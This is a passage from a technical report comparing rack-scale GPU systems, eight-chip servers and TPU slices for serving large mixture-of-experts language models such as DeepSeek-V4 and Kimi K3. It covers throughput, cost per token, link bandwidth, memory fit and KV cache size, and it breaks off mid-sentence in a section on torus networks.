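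Copying experts in the middle of every layer requires fast links. One Qwen3-235B expert is 36 MB, which takes 40 microseconds to send at 900 GB/s and 720 microseconds at 50 GB/s. Training and prefill therefore gain a benefit from rack-wide links that simple counts of token traffic don't include. Decode benefits less because, as Wei and colleagues found, the time spent reading memory largely masks uneven computation.

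### GB200 racks against B200 servers

SemiAnalysis measured the combined effect on real hardware in May 2026. It ran DeepSeek R1 on a GB200 NVL72 rack and on B200 servers that exchanged data over Ethernet. Both systems stored each weight in half a byte, ran the same NVIDIA serving software, and used separate chips for prefill and decode. Both used speculative decoding, in which the software drafts several tokens and the model checks them in one pass. Every request had 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 of output.

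The testers varied the number of simultaneous requests from four to more than 16,000. More requests meant more tokens per chip but a slower answer for each user. SemiAnalysis interpolated between the runs to compare the systems at equal speeds. For the cost comparison, it assumed that the rack cost $2.21 per chip-hour, 13 percent more than the servers at $1.95.

| Tokens per second per user | Rack: tokens per second per chip | Servers: tokens per second per chip | Rack's throughput relative to servers | Servers' cost per token relative to rack |
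|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | 1.96 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | 3.87 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | 2.91 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 225 | 262 | 241 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The rack was much cheaper per token between about 100 and 150 tokens per second per user. At 25, the rack's higher price cancelled nearly all of its throughput advantage, and at 225 and above the servers were cheaper. Only the servers could reach 300.

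The layouts help explain the pattern. In the slowest runs, both systems had so many requests that each expert had plenty of work, and both spread the experts over four chips. In the fastest runs, both had at most a few dozen requests and used groups of eight chips. The layouts differed in the runs between these extremes, where the rack used groups of 16 or 32 chips and the servers used groups of eight.

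No run spread the experts over all 72 chips. The largest groups used 32 chips for decode and another four or 12 for prefill. A 72-chip rack can hold two copies of the smaller, 36-chip layout, so the result is more direct evidence for fast links among 16 to 32 chips than for a 72-chip domain.

The exact size of the peak is uncertain because the servers had a run at 126 tokens per second, but the rack's nearest runs were at 91 and 164. The rack's throughput per chip fell from 7,698 to 1,149 between those two points, so the ratio at 125 could be anywhere from 1.2 to 8.2. It is more certain that the rack had a large advantage. At 164 tokens per second, it produced twice as much per chip as the servers did at 151, even though its users got faster answers.

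SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to Ethernet being too slow for the exchanges to finish while the chips compute. But none of the B200 runs it lists sent expert traffic over Ethernet during decode, because their groups never exceeded eight chips. The test therefore measures what operators lose by keeping groups narrow, not how badly a wide group would run on Ethernet or whether a 32-chip group would need the full 900 GB/s.

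In its run at 91 tokens per second, the rack produced about 5,300 output tokens per second for each decode chip. If each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, as in DeepSeek's setup, each token generates up to 9.7 MB of traffic. This gives a rough average of 51 GB/s per chip, before counting drafted tokens that the model rejected. A 50 GB/s network card could not keep up. NVLink can carry far more than this average, although the exchanges come in bursts that need more bandwidth than the average.

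### Longer contexts, larger models and newer racks

Requests of 1,024 tokens are much shorter than those of coding agents, which have become a major source of demand. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays 393 recorded traces from the coding agent Claude Code. In the runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. The system can usually read most of the input from its cache, so memory and cache transfers matter more than in the R1 test.

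SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* uses this workload to compare B300 servers with the GB300 NVL72, a rack of the same generation. At 70 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost 0.9 cents on the rack and 3.7 cents on the servers. At 111 tokens per second, they cost 2.8 cents on the rack and 7.3 cents on the servers. At 151, the servers were cheaper, with a million tokens costing 17.9 cents on the rack and 12.1 cents on the servers. With R1, the rack had only a small advantage at 70 tokens per second, but it kept an advantage up to higher speeds.

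The way SemiAnalysis counts chips may exaggerate these savings. For systems with separate prefill and decode chips, it counts only one kind when calculating cost, and it warns that this makes comparisons with combined systems unreliable. One GB300 layout had 24 prefill chips and 16 decode chips. Counting only the 16 could understate such a system's cost by a factor of 2.5, which would explain more than half of the fourfold gap at 70 tokens per second and nearly all of the gap at 111.

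SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that GB300 systems used groups of 32 decode chips for the middle range of speeds, the same width as in the R1 test. Coding agents often start sub-agents with no cached context. Because the wider systems handled more sessions at once, bursts of these sub-agents made users wait longer for the first token.

Memory affects how widely an operator can spread a model. The GB200 and GB300 racks both have 72 chips, yet SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* found up to 2.83 times as much throughput per chip on the GB300 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis credits the 50 percent increase in memory per chip, which allowed a wider layout than the GB200 could hold.

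The results for Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, are harder to interpret. With 8,192 tokens of input, a GB200 rack peaked at 12,587 tokens per second per chip, 3.13 times the peak of 4,021 for B200 servers. However, only the rack separated prefill from decode, and it handled thousands of simultaneous requests while the servers handled at most 64. The rack also reached its peak with eight decode chips, which would fit in one server.

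Two Kimi runs on the rack itself are better evidence about width. They produced almost the same number of tokens per chip, but each user got 23 tokens per second when the decode group had eight chips and 36 when it had 16. In a later comparison covering Kimi K2.5 and its successors, SemiAnalysis found that the GB200 rack produced 2.4 times as much per chip as the B200 at 64 tokens per second per user, but the B200 produced 3 percent more at 103.

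Racks don't always have an advantage in the middle range. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* found that B200 and B300 servers gave more throughput per dollar than the corresponding racks on MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis attributes this to software, because the program that assigns requests to chips became a bottleneck and nobody had tuned the code for wide expert groups on this model. Quilici and colleagues found another problem when they divided a long session's work so that each of four chips kept its own part of the cache. Sessions sometimes returned to a chip that didn't have their history, which then had to be recomputed, and throughput fell to 60 percent of what plain tensor parallelism achieved.

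Some of these disadvantages may disappear as software improves, while others depend on what customers want. On the very large Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X, which has no rack-scale version, beat a GB300 rack on performance per dollar for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds.

At very high speeds, software can matter more than the network. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, which runs the whole decode process as one continuous program instead of thousands of short ones. On a single B200 server, it reached 340 tokens per second with the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5, compared with a previous best of 181 on a GB300 rack. TileRT serves one request at a time, so its output per chip is low. SemiAnalysis notes that the rack's wider links make no difference when serving a single request. Xiaomi and the Chinese developer Z.ai already use TileRT for premium fast services.

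NVIDIA makes much larger claims for the racks it sells. It reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72 on the V4-Pro agent workload, at 160 tokens per second per user. Both racks have 72 chips, so a wider domain can't explain the difference. The choice of speed also favours the newer rack. In SemiAnalysis's data, the GB300 system could handle only about one conversation at 151 tokens per second, so almost any system that could serve several users at 160 would look many times better.

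### How wide a group is worth building

NVIDIA compared two group sizes on the same GB200 rack, which separates the effect of width from other differences between systems. It reported that when serving R1 at 100 tokens per second per user, groups of 32 chips produced up to 1.8 times as many tokens per chip as groups of eight. This is also a vendor's figure, but it is plausible given SemiAnalysis's ratio of 2.23 between the rack and the servers at the same speed.

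Experts can be spread this widely without the rack's 130 TB/s of total NVLink bandwidth, though NVIDIA calls that impractical. DeepSeek spread prefill over 32 chips in four servers, and the Perplexity measurement used 128 H100s. Those systems worked, but they spent much of their time on communication.

Simulations suggest smaller gains from still wider groups. *MoEntwine* (Tang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an NVL72 rack runs DeepSeek-V3's MoE layers about 37 percent faster per chip than four eight-chip servers. A 256-chip group on wafer-scale hardware, which connects many processors on one large piece of silicon, would add another 39 percent. The estimate covers only the MoE layers and assumes software the researchers designed for wafer-scale chips.

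*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* compares running one copy of R1 across 256 chips with running eight copies on 32 chips each. It simulates B200s with 900 GB/s inside each group of 32, and 900, 300 or 100 GB/s in the 256-chip group. With contexts of 2,048 tokens, the eight smaller groups matched the throughput of the large group at 900 GB/s once the batch was big enough to keep the chips busy. Each chip in the large group had only one expert, but that expert received eight times as many tokens as an expert in a smaller group, so the total work per chip was the same.

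At 16,384 tokens the large group did better, even when its links ran at 300 GB/s, because it had more free memory. It holds one set of expert weights instead of the eight sets that eight copies need. At the study's assumed two bytes per parameter, removing seven sets frees about 9.2 TB, enough to cache roughly 8,000 more conversations of that length.

This advantage shrinks if the weights or caches take up less memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's much smaller cache makes memory less scarce at a given context length, but agents' contexts are now several times longer than those simulated. Uneven loads also favour smaller groups. The study concludes that eight groups of 32 are more balanced and cost-efficient, given the price of connecting all 256 chips at full speed.

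### How fast the links need to be

A group of 32 or 64 chips may still not need NVLink's full speed or NVIDIA's expensive switches. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) examines this by modelling DeepSeek-V3's decode phase on groups of 64 and 256 H100-class chips. It covers average contexts of 512 and 4,096 tokens, and limits of 15, 40 or 100 milliseconds per token (67, 25 or 10 tokens per second per user).

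The model compares four networks. One resembles an NVL72 rack, with switches that give each chip 450 GB/s to any other. Another joins eight-chip servers over a 50 GB/s network. The remaining two have no switches. In a torus, the design Google uses for TPUs, each chip has direct links to six neighbours. In a full mesh, each chip has direct links to all the others in its row along each of three dimensions, which makes nine links in a 64-chip group. In both designs, data for any other chip has to pass through intermediate ones. Each chip still has 450 GB/s of total bandwidth, but exchanges take longer than with switches.

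Choi and colleagues found that the switchless networks were 20.6 to 56.2 percent more cost-effective than the switched rack, and that the full mesh was the best choice overall. They also found the rack's links faster than most workloads needed. Slowing them to the most economical speed, usually 150 or 300 GB/s, raised throughput per dollar by 6 to 27 percent.

Slower networks do well in this model because the chips overlap communication with computation, as DeepSeek's do in training and prefill. Suppose a layer needs 100 microseconds of computation and 60 of communication. Doing one after the other takes 160 microseconds. If the software splits the batch in two, each half needs 50 microseconds of computation and 30 of communication. One half can communicate while the other computes, so the chips never wait and the layer takes about 100 microseconds. A network twice as fast would shorten each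 half's communication to 15 microseconds, but the layer would still take about 100.

Splitting a small batch can make it take longer. When only a few users share the chips, most of the computation time goes into reading weights, and each half of the batch still needs nearly all of them. Suppose again that the whole batch takes 100 microseconds of computation, but now only 20 of communication. Each half might need 90 microseconds of computation instead of 50. The two halves would then take 180 microseconds, while the undivided batch would take 120 even without overlapping computation and communication.

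Tight latency limits force operators into this second case, because only small batches can meet those limits. In the model, a switched network with 150 GB/s links nearly matched one with 450 GB/s links when users could wait more than 60 milliseconds per token. Speculative decoding extended that range down to about 40 milliseconds, since checking several drafted tokens at once works like a larger batch. At 15 milliseconds, overlap no longer helped, and the switched rack had clearly higher throughput per chip. The switchless networks still had higher throughput per dollar because they were cheaper.

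Long contexts also lead to small batches, because the caches fill the memory. Overlapping communication with computation then helps little, but the exchanges are small too, so extra bandwidth makes less difference. In most scenarios 50 GB/s was still too slow, because communication took longer than computation and overlap could not hide all of it.

These findings conflict less with SemiAnalysis's test than they might seem to. The tightest limit that Choi and colleagues set for H100s corresponds to 67 tokens per second per user. In the R1 test, the rack's cost advantage over servers was only 6 percent at 60 tokens per second and 19 percent at 75. It became large above 100, where the H100 model has no results.

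The two studies also compare the rack with different alternatives. SemiAnalysis used separate eight-chip groups, while every network in the model has at least 64 chips. The modeled network that joined eight-chip servers at 50 GB/s was less cost-effective than the other three, perhaps partly because of the H100's memory. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which is too little for V3's 671 billion parameters at one byte each, so every copy has to extend beyond one server. Eight B200s can hold V3 at half a byte per parameter. The model's results therefore support using cheaper switches and slower links in wide groups, but they are little evidence that narrow groups are enough.

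Choi and colleagues make some assumptions that favour the cheaper networks. They use catalogue prices, which large buyers may not pay, though the most economical bandwidth changed only when they assumed much lower network costs. They also assume that an operator can make up for slower groups of chips by building more groups. But Quilici and colleagues describe power as a critical constraint for data centres. An operator that can't add more chips will care about throughput per chip, and the switched rack had the highest throughput per chip in every scenario.

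Newer chips may also need faster links to stay busy. Choi and colleagues expect Blackwell's 900 GB/s to be enough for switchless networks. In their model, Rubin's memory is 6.57 times as fast as the H100's but its links are only four times as fast, which leaves less computation time to hide the data exchanges between chips. With short contexts and a limit of 10 milliseconds per token, the torus and the full mesh would need 3,600 GB/s per chip to match a switched rack, twice the 1,800 GB/s the model assumes for Rubin. Shorter fixed delays would also help, and in the ideal case with none, the full mesh would match the switched rack at 1,800 GB/s.

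### Sending less data

Operators could also send less data per token. Liu and colleagues do this with EchoMoE, which modifies an existing model. It works because a token's representation changes only slightly from one layer to the next. In DeepSeek-V3, the inputs to neighbouring MoE layers have an average cosine similarity of 93.7 percent, where 100 percent means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

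EchoMoE sends a token's full representation once every few layers, and every chip keeps a copy. In the layers that follow, the chips exchange only a compressed description of what has changed. They also compress the experts' results. The main test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers. Over four layers, the chips would normally send 8,192 numbers per token to each remote server that holds the token's experts, and get 8,192 back. With EchoMoE, they send one full list of 2,048 and three compressed lists of 512, and get back four compressed lists of 768. The total falls from 16,384 numbers to 6,656.

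On 32 chips in four servers, traffic between servers fell by 58 percent and throughput rose by 22.6 percent. Prefill became 23 percent faster but decode only 7 percent, because decode spends more of its time on memory and fixed delays. On slower Ethernet links, throughput rose to as much as 2.38 times its previous level.

The modified model scored 3.8 percentage points lower on average across 18 benchmarks, and four other models lost between 2.4 and 5.9 points. That is a large drop for an operator that already has fast links. An operator with only slow Ethernet might accept it, especially if the alternative is serving a smaller model.

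## How much serving fits inside one server

An operator can avoid the network between servers if one server has enough memory for the whole model. A current eight-chip server can hold the weights of any open model discussed so far, including Kimi K3. It is harder to say whether that server can also serve enough users at a reasonable cost.

### Room for the weights

Xu and colleagues estimate the smallest number of chips for a model with a simple division, rounded up:

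N = (P × b + R) / (u × M)

P is the number of parameters and b the number of bytes per parameter. R is the memory for KV caches and other working data, M is the memory of one chip, and u is the fraction of M that the software can use. Operators typically set u between 0.8 and 0.9, and Xu and colleagues use 0.8.

Leaving R aside for now, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 GB, of which 64 GB is usable, so the model needs 11 H100s, three more than a server holds. Xu and colleagues list 180 GB for a B200, or 144 GB usable, so five B200s are enough.

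The table repeats the calculation for three newer models, using the sizes of the files their developers released. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The size for Kimi K3 comes from Hyperstack, a cloud company.

| Model | Weights | H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | B200 (180 GB) | B300 or Rubin (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
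| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284 billion parameters | 149 GB | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 671 GB | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | 805 GB | 13 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 25 | 14 | 11 | 7 |

An eight-chip H100 server can hold only the smallest of these models, while a B300 server can hold any of them. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the figure for V4-Pro by loading the model onto one four-chip server of a GB300 rack. Each chip held 217 GB out of a usable 230 GB, partly because every chip keeps its own copy of the weights outside the experts. That left about 13 GB per chip for everything else.

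Larger chips account for only part of the change. Memory per chip grew 3.6 times from the H100 to the B300, and quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, reduced the memory needed for weights by a similar factor. According to NVIDIA (2026), its four-bit format reduces that memory about 3.5 times compared with 16-bit weights and 1.8 times compared with eight-bit weights. The reductions are smaller than four and two times because every 16 weights share an eight-bit scale factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight. At that average, DeepSeek-V3 takes 377 GB, which fits on two 288 GB chips, according to vLLM (2026). Kimi K2 originally needed at least 16 H200s, in two servers, at one byte per parameter. Its successor, K2 Thinking, came with four-bit weights and needed eight.

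Quantising a finished model can make it less accurate. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, reduced this problem by simulating four-bit weights during the later stages of training, so the four-bit version is the standard one.

Models could still outgrow the server. NVIDIA says its Rubin chip has 288 GB of memory, the same as the previous generation. Eight of these chips have about 1,840 GB of usable memory. At K3's average of 0.56 bytes per parameter, that is enough for about 3.3 trillion parameters with no room for caches, and K3 already has 85 percent of that number.

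### Room for conversations

The memory that KV caches add varies widely between models. A million tokens would take up 516 GB in Llama 3.1 405B's format and 70 GB in DeepSeek-V3's. For DeepSeek-V4, vLLM calculates 10.3 GB at two bytes per number and roughly half that at the precision used in practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 GB per million, plus a limited amount for the most recent tokens.

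Kimi K3 has a cache that grows with the length of the conversation in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 compress all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that a million-token conversation needs about 26 GB of memory, compared with about 2.7 TB for a model of the same depth and width that used ordinary attention in every layer. The estimate assumes values for some model dimensions that Moonshot hasn't published.

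With these figures, Xu and colleagues' formula shows when K3 no longer fits in one server of 288 GB chips. The weights alone need seven chips. Adding a hundred simultaneous conversations of 88,000 tokens each, the median input in SemiAnalysis's coding-agent benchmark, brings the total to eight. If each conversation is a million tokens long, the total is 19 chips.

Even that last load could be split among separate eight-chip servers. Each server has about 283 GB left after the weights, enough for ten of the million-token conversations, so ten servers could handle all hundred. They would use 80 chips, compared with 19 for a single group, because each server would hold its own copy of the weights.

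The calculation gives a high estimate of what one server can hold, because it assumes that the chips can divide the caches evenly. With tensor parallelism, they usually can't do this for K3, because its compressed cache doesn't split by attention head as an ordinary cache does. Each chip then keeps a full copy, and the server has room for one conversation of a million tokens, or about 16 of 88,000 tokens each.

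vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes the same difficulty. The model "can barely fit" in one B300 server, and tensor parallelism gives each user fast answers but low total throughput because little cache space is left. The settings in vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a deployment guide, ease the shortage by using 95 percent of each chip's memory and storing the cache at one byte per number. Together these could make room for about four times as many conversations.

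Better cache management can also postpone the move to a second server. *Serving DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by Together AI, a company that hosts open models, describes early tests on a single B200 server. V4 keeps a compressed cache of the whole context and an exact record of roughly the last 128 tokens. Together AI's software had been saving these records at many points so that later requests could reuse them. Keeping only the records most likely to be useful raised the server's capacity from about 1.2 million tokens to 3.7 million, enough for 42 conversations of 88,000 tokens each.

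Cloudflare, which runs open models in its own data centres, stores the cache for Kimi K2.6 at one byte per number instead of two. This doubled the context held in memory from 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million, according to Bhayani (2026) in *Cloudflare increases LLM concurrency through precision reduction without quality loss*. With the same number of users, each token takes roughly 5 to 9 percent longer because the chips have to convert the cached values before using them.

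Most of these examples involve much longer inputs than the average request. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different providers. By late 2025 the average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. The cache for a request of that size would take up 450 MB in DeepSeek-V3's format. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 tokens of input and made up a growing share of the traffic.

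### What operators deploy

Published instructions for serving these models often start with one server or part of one. vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4 Flash* uses four chips per copy of the model by default, half of a B200 server, and includes a single-chip setup for NVIDIA's DGX Station workstation. NVIDIA offers a setup for running V4-Pro with its full context of about a million tokens on one server of eight H200s.

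Larger deployments don't always have larger groups of chips. When NVIDIA separates prefill from decode for V4-Flash, the total rises from four chips to 12 B200s or 28 H200s. But the 28 H200s form seven groups of four chips, four groups for prefill and three for decode. The groups send KV caches to one another, while the exchanges between experts stay inside each group. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) describes a similar deployment for prompts of 200,000 tokens, with four eight-chip servers for prefill and one for decode. Each prefill server divides a prompt among its eight chips.

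Operators with older chips have reason to work hard to fit a model within one server. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare runs Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on eight H100s. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up at least 500 GB of the server's 640 GB. Cloudflare wrote its own serving software, which uses less memory for intermediate results. sysdesign-wiki's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (2026) puts the space left for caches at just over 30 GiB. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* says the company serves these models from data centres close to its users. An operator with many small sites gains less from a rack, because each site has fewer simultaneous users to use its capacity.

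Kimi K3 is the main exception among open models. It fits in one server only if that server has the newest chips, such as eight B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. On B200s it needs at least 16 chips, and Google Cloud deploys it on 16 GB200s across four machines in one rack. vLLM's setup for H200s uses tensor parallelism across two servers and requires InfiniBand between them. The weights need only 25 H100s by the formula, but Hyperstack used 32 because the number of chips has to divide evenly into both the model's 96 attention heads and its width of 7,168.

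These larger K3 deployments need several servers for capacity, as did Meta's two-server deployment of Llama 3.1 405B, but none of them needs a whole rack for capacity. Moonshot still recommends 64 or more tightly linked chips for K3, which Hyperstack attributes to efficiency. vLLM's guide lists eight chips as the minimum but recommends several servers for production traffic. SemiAnalysis likewise presents wide expert groups as a way to improve performance per dollar, which fits its finding that racks are much cheaper than servers at some speeds.

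Software projects write default instructions so that a new user can get a model running. These instructions are good evidence of what a server can do but weaker evidence of what large operators do, because a company with thousands of simultaneous users has much more to gain from a custom layout.

### Which models receive the traffic

Public usage data shows heavy use of models that fit easily in one server. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data up to 9 September, the ten most-used models processed about 80 trillion tokens. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 17 trillion, or 21 percent. MiniMax M3, whose 432 billion parameters would fit on two 288 GB chips even at one byte each, processed another 3.4 trillion. V4-Pro and Kimi K3 were not in the top ten. These figures don't give the total share that fits in one server, because the ranking doesn't list model sizes,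 including that of the leading model, Tencent's Hy4 preview, which processed 19.7 trillion tokens.

Earlier data seem to show a shift towards larger models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that, among open models on OpenRouter, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share during 2025 while medium and large models gained. But they classed any model with at least 70 billion parameters as large. Their examples include gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, a size that can run on one or two desktop machines. DeepSeek's models, the most used open models, did include V3 and R1, which need at least an H200 server at one byte per parameter.

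OpenRouter also misses much small-model use, because companies and individuals often run these models on their own hardware. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that total use of small models may have grown even as the models' share on the platform fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a Mozilla.ai article, makes the same objection to treating the falling share as a fall in demand.

Smaller models are also taking over work that recently required larger ones. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash outperformed the previous best open model, the much larger Kimi K2.6, on code and mathematical reasoning, though it trailed V4-Pro on factual knowledge. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters, before the final stages of training, which included distillation (training a model to imitate the outputs of other models). V4.1-Flash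 has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in a lookup memory. Even at one byte each, they would all fit on four 288 GB chips. DeepSeek says the model still falls short of much larger ones on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

A model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of requests or computing time. Suppose a service receives 99 chat requests of 1,000 tokens each and one agent request of 99,000 tokens. The agent request is 1 percent of the requests but contains half of the tokens. Suppose also that V4.1-Flash, which uses 8 billion parameters for each input token, handles the chat requests, and Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion according to its model card, *Kimi K3*, handles the agent request. If nearly all the tokens are input, K3 does 93 percent of the arithmetic.

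| Share of the total | 99 chat requests to V4.1-Flash | One agent request to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 99% | 1% |
| Tokens | 50% | 50% |
| Arithmetic | 7% | 93% |

The real differences could be smaller. Agents can reuse cached results for most of their input, which saves arithmetic without reducing the token count. Chip time also depends on more than arithmetic, since decode spends much of its time reading memory. Still, small models could easily process most of the world's tokens while large models occupy most of the chips.

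Spending can diverge from token counts too. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models grew to more than half of OpenRouter's usage between March and July 2026, while the company's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent. Two of the ten leading models in September were free versions, so price may explain part of their popularity. OpenRouter warns that its token counts don't measure requests, users or spending.

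### What the largest providers do not publish

OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, and companies that buy access straight from the developers. Those developers have the most simultaneous users, so they have the best chance of keeping a large group of chips busy. They may well run most of their computing on racks or pods, even if most models and most separate deployments fit in one server.

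OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the figures needed to work out how much of their serving fits inside one server. Xu and colleagues note that the parameter counts and detailed designs of GPT, Claude and Gemini models are generally undisclosed. The companies also don't report how many chips run one copy of a model, how they divide experts among chips, what share of tokens and chip-hours each model accounts for, or how much of their inference runs on racks and pods.

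Outside estimates of model size don't help much. Xu and colleagues cite estimates for GPT-4 that range from about 400 billion to 1.8 trillion parameters. At 4.5 bits per parameter, even a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would fit on five 288 GB chips, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models may be much larger.

An operator can use a rack as a collection of separate servers, so counting the racks each company owns would not be enough either. Zhu and colleagues argue that the rack is becoming the standard unit for deploying large models because models keep growing and agents are consuming more tokens. But in their test on a GB300 rack, each copy of V4-Pro occupied a single four-chip server. The links between servers carried the weights to new copies as they started, loading all the copies in about a third of a second.

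## How chip makers build networks for inference and for training

Chip makers choose the layout of a network years before customers use it, so a new rack or pod reflects a forecast of what customers will need. The hardware is therefore only indirect evidence about whether inference is coming to need the same networks as training. One copy of a model may also use only some of the chips in a scale-up domain, the group of chips that can share fast links.

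### One rack for both jobs

NVIDIA sells the same 72-chip rack for training and inference, and training alone might justify building it, even if eight chips were enough to serve every model. *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, an October 2026 article from the scheduling software company SkyPilot, cites a Hugging Face test in which training throughput fell 43 percent when tensor parallelism moved from NVLink to InfiniBand. It also cites research on training with each layer's experts spread over 64 chips. Unoptimised communication can take up to 60 percent of the training time on ordinary eight-chip servers, while a 72-chip rack keeps all 64 chips on NVLink.

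A job gets the full benefit of a rack's NVLink network only if all its chips are in that rack. SkyPilot explains that failures, and jobs that finish at different times, leave free servers scattered across racks. Suppose four racks each have four free four-chip servers, for a total of 64 free chips. A training job that needs 64 chips on one NVLink network can't start, but sixteen copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could run, since Zhu and colleagues ran each copy on a single four-chip server. Small serving jobs are convenient for filling such gaps, whether or not they benefit from the rack's wide links.

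Operators may also leave part of a rack idle on purpose. SkyPilot argues that using fewer of a rack's servers makes jobs significantly more reliable, presumably because a spare server can replace one that fails. It also advertises that better scheduling yields 27 percent more usable chips from the same racks.

Other makers link even more chips. Zhu and colleagues list a 128-chip version of AMD's Helios rack and Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 Ascend chips. A single model can fit in the memory of far fewer chips. AMD's MI455X has 432 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, so by Xu and colleagues' formula, five of them can hold the weights of Kimi K3. The other chips in a large system could speed up that copy by sharing its experts, run more copies, or train another model.

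### Ironwood pods and slices

Google made Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, generally available in November 2025, promising "to power the age of inference". Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, said that Google designed the links between chips for synchronous communication across the whole 9,216-chip pod (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Ironwood is also a training machine, so this doesn't mean a serving job needs a whole pod. Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* recommends it for both intensive pretraining and inference dominated by decode. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025) write in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are both trained and served on TPUs. Anthropic has committed to more than a million of the chips, mainly for training but also for inference, according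 to Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) in the SemiAnalysis article *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. A buyer on that scale has good reason to want one machine for both jobs, so it can move chips between them as demand changes.

Customers can rent part of a pod, called a slice. At launch, Google planned to offer only two sizes, 256 and 9,216 chips. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* now lists common slices of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 chips, and larger ones up to the whole pod. Four chips make up one host, Google's equivalent of a server. The inference guide Google Cloud recommends on that page covers serving from a single host.

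The published serving examples also use few chips. In vLLM's *Qwen3 32B*, a model with 32 billion parameters runs on one Ironwood chip. Google engineers served Qwen3.5-397B, an MoE model whose weights take up 400 GB, on four chips in a single host. Software treats each chip as two devices, so the engineers spread the model's 512 experts over eight devices, 64 on each. Their first layout would have copied the KV cache onto every device, which would have left room for only about 200 simultaneous requests instead of the planned 512. They instead gave each device the whole cache for only its own share of the requests, which solved the problem without adding chips.

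Ibarra and colleagues tested Ironwood with the same model and the same eight-device layout. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost about 18 cents on Ironwood, 22 cents on the B200 and 28 cents on the B300. Ironwood's advantage came mostly from a lower price per chip-hour, so it has little to do with the size of the pod. A GB300 rack that ran prefill and decode on separate chips delivered about 30 percent more performance per dollar than Ironwood at moderate response times. Ironwood still ran both phases on the same chips because outside customers didn't yet have well-tuned software for separating them.

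Larger models need larger slices, but these are still a tiny part of a pod. An Ironwood chip has 192 GiB of memory, or about 206 GB. By Xu and colleagues' formula, Kimi K3's four-bit weights need ten chips, which means a 16-chip slice. Ironwood can't do four-bit arithmetic directly, and an operator that stored the weights at one byte per parameter would need 17 chips, which means a 32-chip slice. Ray's *TPU serving* explains how to run one model across several hosts. None of these examples shows how Google serves Gemini, which may use much larger groups of chips.

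### How a torus carries traffic

Ironwood uses the switchless torus described earlier. The chips form a three-dimensional grid, and each links to its neighbours in all three dimensions. An extra link joins the last chip in each row to the first, which turns the row into a ring and roughly halves the longest trip data takes. One rack holds a cube of 64 chips, four along each side. Optical circuit switches, which use mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another, join up to 144 cubes into a pod.

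Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Google's technical account of Ironwood's successors, calculate the longest path in a torus of 1,024 chips with sides of 8, 8 and 16. The farthest chip is halfway around each ring, so the path is

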